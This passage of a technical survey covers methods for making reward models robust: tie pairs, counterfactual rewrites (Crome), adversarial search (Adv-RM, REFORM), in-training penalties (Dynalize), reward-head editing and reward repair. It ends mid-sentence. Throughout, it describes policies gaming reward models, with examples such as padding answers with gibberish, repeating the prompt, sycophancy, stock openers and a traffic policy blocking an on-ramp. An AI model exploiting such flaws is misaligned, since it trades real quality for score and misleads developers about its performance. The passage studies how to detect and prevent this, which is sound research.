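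Ties cause a different problem when people do want the feature in some cases. Suppose the 100 comparisons in the length example come from requests for detailed explanations, where longer answers are better, and a developer adds 300 ties from quick factual questions, where length doesn't matter. A reward model with a single bonus for length would set it at 0.30 for both, although the right values are 1.39 and 0. A network that reads the prompt could learn the difference, but only if the ordinary pairs and the ties make clear which prompts call for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people usually preferred the more structured of two answers, so a developer who assumed that lists never affect quality, and made thousands of ties by adding them, would be training the reward model to ignore something that people want.

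## Rewriting responses to change one property at a time

Developers add ties to teach a reward model which properties to ignore. They can also teach it which properties to reward, for example by making a response less accurate and changing nothing else. The original and edited versions form a counterfactual pair. If they are equally long, polite and well formatted, only accuracy can explain why one is better, so the reward model can't predict the label from length.

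### Why no edit is perfect

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, define an answer's ideal counterfactual as the text that would have resulted if one property had been different and everything else that shaped the answer, such as the writer's habits, had stayed the same. Nobody can observe this text, because the writer produced only one answer, so the researchers have a language model approximate it by rewriting the answer.

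Even the ideal text might differ from the original in more than one property, because the definition allows a change to have its usual effects on the rest of the answer. For example, if the writer had included a missing step in a proof, the proof would have been longer. A rewriter could cut words elsewhere to keep the length constant, but that would change something else.

### How Crome makes its pairs

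Srivastava and colleagues call their method Crome, for "Causally Robust Reward Modeling". It adds pairs to an existing preference dataset in five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt and its two responses. It names five properties that should determine quality, and lists what would raise or lower each.
2. Gemini rewrites the preferred response to be worse in one property at a time, and the rejected response to be better in one property at a time. Each of the ten new versions forms a pair with the response it came from.
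3. A language model checks that each edit clearly changed the intended property and left the others alone.
4. Crome moves pairs of responses, both original and edited, to unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.
5. Crome filters the new pairs as RRM does, keeping those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction is off by more than 0.2.

Nobody has to list the spurious features, because Gemini names only the properties that should matter. The reward model then trains on all the pairs at once, with the usual logistic loss for the original and edited pairs and the tie loss given earlier for the ties, both weighted equally. (The paper prints the tie loss with the opposite sign, which would push tied scores apart. This is presumably a misprint.)

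Crome starts with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It generates roughly 11 new pairs for each original, and about 2.5 of them pass the checks. Filtering by the ordinary model's errors can raise the share of wrong labels, as selecting ties by score difference can. If 5% of the generated pairs had wrong labels and all of those passed, 22% of the new pairs used in training would have wrong labels.

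### One prompt from start to finish

One prompt in the dataset asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred response has a table with rows for greenhouse gases and land use, explains that the gases trap heat, and adds that there are many other causes. The rejected response has nearly the same table without the explanations and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

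Gemini picks accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It makes the preferred response less accurate by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that global warming has one major cause. It makes the format worse by turning the table into running text. It makes the response less clear by deleting the explanation that the gases trap heat. It makes the rejected response more complete by adding that explanation, an example about deforestation and a note that other causes exist.

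Nine of the ten edits pass the check. The failure is a shorter version of the rejected response, which lost the table's header row.

Some of the edits that passed changed more than one property. Deleting the explanation of trapped heat makes the answer shorter and less complete as well as less clear. The version meant only to be wordier also contradicts itself. It says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then that warming happens because sunlight is reflected once the trees are gone. The label is still right, since the edited answer is worse, but a reward model could fit that label by penalising the contradiction and learn nothing about padding.

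Crome could create a tie by attaching the original answer and the "sky brighter" version to a question about becoming an electrician, where both are useless. It keeps the same two answers as an ordinary pair under the original question only if the baseline reward model gives the accurate one less than an 80% chance of being preferred.

### Benchmark results

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models from three language models. For each, they built a pairwise version, which compares two responses directly as RRM's did, and a Bradley-Terry version. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, followed by Crome's lead over RRM in each category, in percentage points:

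| Reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
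| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Crome has the best average in every row, and its largest gains are mostly in Safety. RRM scores highest on Chat Hard in three of the six rows, probably because of its pairs of on-topic and off-topic responses. On Chat, Crome is 0.3 to 1.5 points below even the ordinary reward model in all six rows. It is also slightly less accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0% against 74.6% for the ordinary pairwise Gemma-2-9B model). Ties caused a similar drop in accuracy in the emoji task described earlier.

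The researchers rebuilt reWordBench, because its creators hadn't released it, and tested the models on their version. The ordinary pairwise Gemma-2-9B model was 60.0% accurate, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%. Crome did better on 21 of 23 transformations, but much of its lead comes from being more accurate before the responses were transformed. By the researchers' measure, Crome lost 19.8% of its original accuracy under the transformations and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome is only slightly less brittle.

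The researchers also used the pairwise reward models for best-of-N selection, with N up to 32. GPT-4 compared the chosen responses and was told to judge content over style and length. At N = 4, it preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and RRM's 14%, and the rest were ties. At N = 32, it preferred Crome's 45% of the time and RRM's 22%. At both values of N, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Crome also led on GSM8K.

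On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, choosing among more responses (a larger N) made the answers less safe with every reward model. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% at N = 2 to 42.1% at N = 32 with the ordinary model, and by less with Crome, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

### How much comes from the rewriting model

Gemini's edits must pass some of its extensive knowledge of accuracy and safety to the reward model. To test whether Crome depends on a strong rewriter, the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open model they consider weaker. Crome then scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It still beat RRM, but its lead fell by about half on RewardBench and by 60% on reWordBench.

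Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that Crome's strength doesn't come only from the rewriter's knowledge. This is weak evidence, because Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the largest reward model and could also be passing on knowledge. A better test would have the same rewriter produce the same number of better and worse responses without isolating any property. If that worked equally well, isolating properties would be unnecessary.

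### Why the edited pairs need ties

The researchers also compared several kinds of tie. One kind uses a paraphrase of a response. Another uses a version of the rejected response rewritten to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected one's style. Every version with ties did better than edited pairs alone. Off-topic ties gave the best RewardBench average, while matched-content ties did best on reWordBench. This fits the earlier concern about RRM, since matched-content ties compare two answers to the same prompt, as reWordBench does.

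The 800 hypothetical pairs from earlier show why edits may not be enough. Take the reward model that misjudges correctness in 20% of pairs, and add 800 edited pairs in which the correct version always wins:

| Added pairs | Bonus for being correct | Bonus for being longer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 800 edits, both versions equally long | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 800 edits, correct version always longer | 0.76 | 1.98 |
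| The same 800 edits, plus 800 ties that differ in length | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Training on perfect edits, which change only correctness, makes the reward model give correctness more weight. It barely changes the model's bonus for length, because length never varies in those edits. Edits that add words whenever they improve the answer make the bias toward length much worse. Crome's actual edits are more mixed, since the longer version is the rejected one in its edits for conciseness.

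### What Crome's theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that edited pairs can identify the true reward even when there are many spurious attributes. The proof assumes that:

- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two of them, and most of the weights are zero.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
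- Each edit flips exactly one causal attribute.
- The data contain the exact difference in true reward for each pair, where a preference label would give only its direction.

Among all the weights that fit the data, the method chooses those with the smallest total absolute value. With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, the error in the weights is then, with high probability, at most

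4√2 · T · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

where T is the total size of the true weights, leaving out roughly the k/80 largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so adding many more of them hardly affects the bound.

The bound is too loose to be useful for the experiments, which used five attributes per prompt. With k = 5, k/80 is less than one, so T includes every weight, and the bound is at least 4.5 times their total size. A reward model with all weights set to zero would have an error no larger than that total.

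The third assumption matters most. If spurious attributes are the same in both versions of every response, they can't explain any of the labels, and the method gives them no weight of their own. But the researchers say that changing a causal attribute can change spurious ones, as when changing clarity also changes length, which is one reason they add off-topic ties. The theorem therefore covers edits that they say they can't reliably make. It leaves out the ties they use to compensate and the original pairs, which still reward spurious features during training.

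### Editing known biases directly

Unlike Crome, which needs a list of what makes answers good, the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues needs a list of biases to remove. For each of the five biases they had measured, they search the reward models' original training data for pairs in which neither response shows the bias. GPT-4o then adds the bias to the rejected response, for instance by filling it with jargon, and the original preferred response remains the winner in the new pair.

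These pairs differ in quality as well as in the bias, so they don't isolate one property. But their labels usually stay correct, because adding jargon to a rejected response that was already worse is unlikely to make it the better one.

The researchers fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples to keep the data from becoming too unusual. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

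| Feature | How often the models choose the version with more of it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For sycophancy and structure, the reward models already preferred responses with the feature about as often as people did, so the training had no excess to remove and overcorrected. Training on ties would not do this. Some of the structure labels may also be wrong, because adding a list could make the rejected response better than the chosen one.

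Training on 1,500 pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The reward models then chose the version with more jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. They chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still well above the human rate of 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs, using many of the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to penalise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, and might do less well on jargon that a policy produces under optimisation.

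### Editing one moment of a robot's behaviour

A preference between two robot clips doesn't show which moment made the difference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, address this by editing the better clip at a single moment. Language models and models that also read images supply all the preference labels, so the method needs no human comparisons. Once they clearly prefer one clip, a language model does the following:

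1. It identifies the steps that probably made the clip better.
2. It spoils one of them with a small change, such as closing the gripper late or shifting the arm slightly. It may smooth the two or three steps on either side, but leaves the rest as it was.
3. It compares the two versions. The method keeps the edited clip only if the change was small and the model judges the result to be worse.

Because the method knows which steps changed, it can add a second loss that applies to individual steps:

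extra loss = Σ(edited steps) log(1 + exp(r_edited − r_original)) + Σ(other steps) (r_original − r_edited)²

Here r_original and r_edited are the learned rewards for the same step in the two clips. The first sum pushes the reward down at the spoiled step, and the second keeps it equal everywhere else.

The researchers tested the full method on eight simulated tasks. It beat the other methods that used AI labels and was competitive with a version of preference learning that took its labels from the true reward. They then removed parts of the method on two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Final performance dropped substantially when they removed the edited clips, and also when they kept the clips but removed the extra loss. Adding the pairs alone was therefore much less useful than also training the reward model on where they differed.

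The edited clips aren't true counterfactuals. If a gripper closes too late, the object may stay on the table, but the edited clip still shows the robot lifting it later. This may do little harm when the reward model scores each state separately, since a lifted object is good however the robot got there. It would matter more for a reward that depends on the history. Language models both make and check the edits, so the check could also miss errors common to both steps.

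### Collecting real failures

A developer can avoid impossible clips by recording actual failures. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures for a real robot arm. They call all of these "counterfactual", although most aren't edits of a particular success:

- An operator guides the arm through a failure by hand, then the robot replays it.
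- The robot attempts the task with its existing policy.
- A person performs the task badly on video.
- A simulator replays a successful run with one stage spoiled, for example by releasing the object too early.

The simulated failures are the closest to counterfactual pairs, and the simulator computes what happens after the change. It also labels each failure automatically, giving 0.2 for each of five milestones reached in order.

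The researchers used each source to adapt Robometer, an existing reward model for robots, and then trained a policy on each adapted version. The policy's reward also included a human label for success. Averaged over three tasks, the policy trained with the unadapted model succeeded 40% of the time, while those trained with adapted versions succeeded 60% to 73.3% of the time. In the cup-stacking task, the unadapted model had scored progress at about 50% before any cup moved, and training on it cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

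Failures guided by hand gave the best average, but the sources that took less work came close. With 20 trials per task, the evidence that failures help is much stronger than the evidence about which source is best.

Adding more failures didn't always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model about as much as five hand-guided runs, but 20 made it worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task and hurt at 25 to 30. The harm may have come from longer training, since training time increased with the amount of data. Low-quality graphics were good enough with five simulated runs per task, but not with ten.

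Thiruvenkadam and colleagues chose how much data to use from each source by testing the reward models on 250 recorded attempts by other policies. How well a reward model ranked those attempts correlated only moderately with the success of the policy trained on it (r = 0.40 over 15 combinations of reward and task, which could be due to chance). The test identified the broken cup-stacking reward, but it was a poor way to choose among the better rewards.

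### A test on human judgements of tutoring

Even people can find it hard to decide which properties make a response good. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) studied tutors' replies to students who had made a mistake. In one example, a student gives 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2. One reply explains that multiplication comes before addition. Another says, "Great try! What was your first step?" The first locates the mistake and scores higher on a weighted checklist, but the human annotators preferred the second because it leads the student towards finding the mistake. So an edit that makes a reply more explicit about the mistake could make it worse teaching.

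The researchers had people compare replies, listed what those people valued, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to improve or worsen replies in one respect at a time. They also made versions that were better or worse in every respect, for a total of 11,346 training pairs. Two annotators checked samples and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels, so the edits mostly had the intended effect.

They then tested reward models on 414 pairs labelled from human judgements:

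| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist scores | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Edited pairs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Checklist scores and edits that locate the mistake better | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Checklist scores and edits that target the misunderstanding better | 74% | 69% | 68% |

The best result, 74%, beat an 8-billion-parameter general reward model that scored 64%. But the gain appeared only in the smallest model, and only with certain subsets of the edits. Petukhova and Kochmar report that both improvements are statistically significant (p = 0.018 and 0.047), but they tried many subsets on the same test pairs, so at least part of the gain could be luck. Correct labels weren't enough, since training on all the edited pairs hardly helped any of the models.

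### Asking people for their reasons

A person who labels a pair often knows why one option is better, and a short explanation can carry the same information as an edited pair. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model could learn to prefer red. An edited clip with a large blue box would separate size from color, and the statement "I prefer this trajectory because it picks up the large box" might do the same.

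Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a vector ψ with a fixed language model. A trainable network turns the robot's behaviour into a vector φ, and the reward is the inner product of φ with a vector θ for the task description. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training applies the usual preference loss to the first part alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. One version of the method also pushes the second part to be equal for the two clips. A looser version only trains the first part to differ more than the second, which suits comparisons where the stated reason only partly explains the choice. Another term keeps the part along ψ from making up the entire reward.

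Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including one in which the large and small objects swapped colours after training. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy when correlations such as that between colour and size changed, and up to twice the baselines' policy performance on new tasks. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that reasons can help without any new pairs.

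Giving "large" as the reason for a choice doesn't automatically teach the network to connect the word to size. If every large box in the training data is red, the network can place redness along the direction for "large" and still satisfy every term in the loss. To rule this out, the data must include other comparisons, such as one in which someone gives the same reason for choosing a large box of another colour.

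## Training on pairs that fool the current reward model

Rewriting responses helps only with properties that a person or language model has identified in advance. A developer can instead search for responses that the current reward model overrates and add them to the training data as rejected examples. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, the developer would find responses of type C, which the reward model badly overrates, and add pairs in which they are rejected.

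*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for practitioners, recommends adding any exploit discovered during training to the reward model's negative examples. But overrated responses are hard to recognise without access to the true reward, because good responses also score highly.

### Searching for disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as a check on the first. Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

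1. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores low. It earns r₁ − λr₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the standardised scores from the two models and λ is 8, 10 or 12. If r₁ is below the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, it gets a large penalty instead.
2. Keep a response only if r₁ is above that average and r₁ − λr₂ is unusually high, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
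3. Pair it with an ordinary response to the same prompt that has an above-average r₁, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search with the new model as the target.

With λ = 10, a response that the first model scores at 2 and the second at −1 earns 2 + 10 = 12, while one that both models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18. The search therefore favors text that the second model scores very low, and misses bad responses that both models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It probably matters most in their experiments with a gold reward model, where the two models differed only in their random seeds and would share any bias in the data.

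Disagreement is a useful warning only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the search.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models and found a different flaw in each. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation. Human annotators judged 50 pairs for each method and confirmed that the attack had produced a worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

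After two rounds of retraining, the search stopped finding failures. Policies trained on the resulting reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score fell less after its peak. Despite these improvements, accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

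Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the responses from the search resemble one another. The search also takes a lot of compute. Two rounds and the final policy training took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

A reward model can also underrate good responses. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for both kinds of error with a method called REFORM, which builds each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To find an underrated good response, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens from a language model trained on the preference data and picks the one that gives the partial response the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find an overrated bad response, it uses a language model trained on reversed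 labels and picks the token that gives the highest reward. REFORM keeps a good response only if the reward model scores it below the original rejected response, and a bad response only if the reward model scores it above the original preferred one.

One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred answer suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelled refusal, which the reward model scored at −3.56, compared with 0.73 for the cat litter answer. The new pair labels the refusal as better, which makes sense if the aim is harmlessness but is debatable if people also want help with harmless pranks. Nobody checks these labels before training. They depend on the assumption that a language model trained on the preferences writes acceptable responses even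 when the search pushes it towards unusual words.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched only near the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggests that these have the most influence on the reward model. This added about 10% to the data, taking one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then altered test responses by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy from these changes than an ordinary reward model or RRM, which used eight times the original data, though capitalisation was an exception. The test may favour REFORM, since some of the responses it found already contained misspellings and padding.

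On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance. The model had to be trained from scratch on all the data. When the researchers instead continued training the existing model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

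They also used the retrained reward model for best-of-16, reinforcement learning and DPO. The answers were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, as judged by Gemini. But they stopped reinforcement learning early, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would remain reliable under longer optimisation.

### A larger set of pairs that did not stop the decline

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested longer optimisation in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model trained on about 30,000 pairs based on clinical psychologists' judgements. During training, another language model read samples of the replies and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Over 200 steps it listed 20 habits,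 including asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during that run, each pairing two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply had none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected reply had at least one of the habits.

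Adding these pairs raised the reward model's test accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained with the new reward model, its score from that model again rose throughout training, but its rating on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations, rose and then fell.

Baldo and colleagues report that most exploits found with the new reward model differed from the old ones, but the two lists overlap considerably. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both. At least five more of the 15 new entries closely match old ones, such as restating the patient's words before a question or turning a question into a menu of options. So the new pairs hadn't reliably fixed even the habits they targeted. Other entries look new, including curt replies such as "Night." These may be an overcorrection, since many of the original habits involved padding. The paper doesn't report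 how often each original habit appeared after retraining, so the pairs may have made some rarer.

### Whether the results conflict

| | Adv-RM | REFORM | Baldo and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How failures are found | A second reward model disagrees | The reward model guides the choice of words | A language model reads replies from policy training |
| Old reward model ranks every added pair wrongly | Yes | Yes | No |
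| Pairs added | About 1,000 a round | About 10% of the original data | About 15,000, half the original data |
| Rounds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy training | Well past the usual peak | Stopped early | 200 steps, past the peak |
| Main result | The decline came later | Slightly less harmful answers | Quality still declined |

The results are compatible, because retraining could delay a decline without preventing it. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long training could continue before the policy became worse than the starting model. Baldo and colleagues asked whether quality eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The two studies also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so their numbers of training steps aren't directly comparable.

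The choice of pairs may explain some of the difference. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies that already had high scores but didn't require the rejected replies to score even higher. Suppose the preferred reply comes from the top quarter of scores for its prompt and the rejected one is equally likely to have any rank. The old reward model would then order about seven pairs in eight correctly, so only about 1,900 of the 15,000 pairs would have fooled it. The real number may be higher, because the listed habits tended to earn reward. But training on pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly changes it. Choosing preferred replies by their old scores could also reinforce flaws that nobody had listed.

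The failures also differed in kind. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal length, and by their basic test its responses fooled the reward model only 8% of the time, compared with 99% for Adv-RM's search. They found that the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The habits in the counselling experiment resemble those quirks. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless once but becomes a problem when most replies do it. Adv-RM would rarely pick out such a reply, because the second reward model would have to give it a very low score. When Adv-RM's search stops succeeding, the reward model may still have milder flaws that a policy can exploit.

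Neither REFORM nor the counselling test shows what repeated retraining could achieve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends labelling new responses from the current policy and adding them to the reward model's data every 2,000 steps. The counselling policy's quality was falling before step 200, so a developer would have needed to update the reward model much sooner.

### Writing penalties during training

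In their main method, Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and use the list of bad habits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 responses with their scores and can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

R = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

where r is the reward model's score. If a habit raises the score by 0.3, using it now costs the policy 0.2. A penalty leaves the list when no response in a step triggers it.

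The researchers tested Dynalize on counselling and on short stories. MindEval rates conversations from 1 to 6, and the creative-writing benchmark scores stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
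| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Dynalize beat even the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so it helped more than stopping early would have. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the average counselling reply still had between one and two such habits, compared with more than four under ordinary training.

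The language model that wrote the penalties also rated the conversations, but ratings of the same conversations by two other models showed similar advantages for Dynalize. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the first model's own judgements about good counselling. Training a policy on those judgements alone would help answer this, but the researchers compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model. Penalties also come late, because the language model can describe a habit only after it appears in the sampled responses.

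A learned detector might catch exploits that nobody has described. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" policy to exploit a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. They report that an Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

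### Editing the reward model's final layer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses known exploits to change a reward model without training it further. Many reward models compute the score as w·h, where h is the response's embedding and w is a list of learned weights called the reward head. HARVE uses matched pairs of answers with almost the same length, one good and one that exploits the reward model, for example by citing invented court cases or dropping necessary legal caveats.

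For each category of exploit, HARVE takes the pairs in which the reward model prefers the exploiting answer and averages the change in h from the good answer to the exploiting one. These averages give a set of directions. If P is the projection onto the space they span, the new weights are

w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose h consists of two numbers, for correctness and polish, with weights of 2 and 1. An exploiting answer scores 1 lower on correctness and 3 higher on polish than a good answer, so its reward is higher by −2 + 3 = 1. With α = 1, the weights become 2.1 and 0.7, and the two answers tie. With α = 1.25, they become 2.125 and 0.625, and the good answer wins by 0.25. Setting α to 1 therefore acts like training on a tie, and a larger α reverses the preference. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5. In this example, the edit also lowers the reward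 for polish in every other answer, including answers where people want polish.

They tested eight reward models and edited each one using the three or four exploit categories in which it did worst. On new pairs from those categories, the models preferred the good answer 62% of the time before editing and 86% afterwards, averaged across models. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points, but its results table implies 24.) In the categories not used for editing, three of the eight models got worse, by up to 1.9 points.

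Ordinary fine-tuning on 157 exploit pairs and 785 general pairs reached only 70% in the targeted categories. This comparison doesn't fairly test retraining in general, because the fine-tuning used little data and froze the reward head, which is the part HARVE edits. The researchers didn't train any policies on the edited reward models, so the results don't show whether editing prevents overoptimisation.

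### Collecting new comparisons of what the policy does

Asking people to compare examples of the policy's latest behaviour removes the need to guess which responses are bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to repair a hand-written reward. In one of their simulations, the reward for controlling a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of all vehicles. The optimised policy blocks the on-ramp with its cars so that other drivers can't join the highway and slow it down.

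Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then learns a correction to add to the original reward, and repeats the process.

If people prefer the reference run, the correction could raise that run's reward or lower the other run's. PBRR favours lowering the other run's reward, because hand-written rewards often fail by giving bad behaviour too much reward. Extra terms in the loss keep the correction close to zero on the preferred run, and on both runs when the original reward already orders them correctly. These terms weaken over successive rounds in case the original reward has other kinds of errors.

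The researchers also tested PBRR on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. In all four tasks, it matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch or repaired the original in other ways, and its policies outperformed the reference policy. Replacing its loss with the ordinary preference loss made the results worse and less stable. But the preference comparisons came from the true reward with random noise added, so the experiments don't test what happens when labellers share a bias.

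Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The corrected reward must agree with all earlier comparisons, so if people had preferred the reference runs, the same policy could not still be optimal for that reward. The proof assumes noiseless labels for every pair of runs and a policy that is exactly optimal for the corrected reward.

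New policies trained on the corrected rewards with different random seeds also did well, so the rewards passed a retraining test like the one McKinney and colleagues used. Training for longer than in the repair phase gave equal or better results for traffic and pandemic restrictions. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made the policy worse, perhaps because the policy had started behaving in ways the comparisons didn't cover.

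## Whether removing one bias moves the problem to another

When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model against known exploits, the policy still exploited it, sometimes in new ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that any repair aimed at a single spurious feature risks leading the policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. For example, penalising length may shorten answers but make them overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues also argue that the usual tests of reward models can't detect this substitution.

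### Why a bias might move

The first of their three premises is that spurious features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality. Language models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so longer answers can be less confident. Adding a higher stated confidence to an answer also tends to raise the score a reward model gives it. A length penalty discourages hedging, and the resulting answers may then score well because they sound more confident.

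Penalising length could increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how the two are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so penalising length could increase sycophancy. But Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other, which suggests that penalising length would reduce sycophancy.

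The second premise is that developers measure a repair on a fixed test distribution. A typical repair estimates how much the score depends on length in a set of test responses, then subtracts that amount from the score. This makes the dependence on length zero for those responses and leaves the dependence on other features unchanged.

The third premise is that the policy is optimised on its own responses, where the features may go together differently.

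### Successful repair, substitution and overcorrection

To define the possible outcomes, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point and KL penalty. One is optimal for the original learned reward and the other for the repaired one. The outcome depends on how the true reward and the average levels of the other spurious features differ between them:

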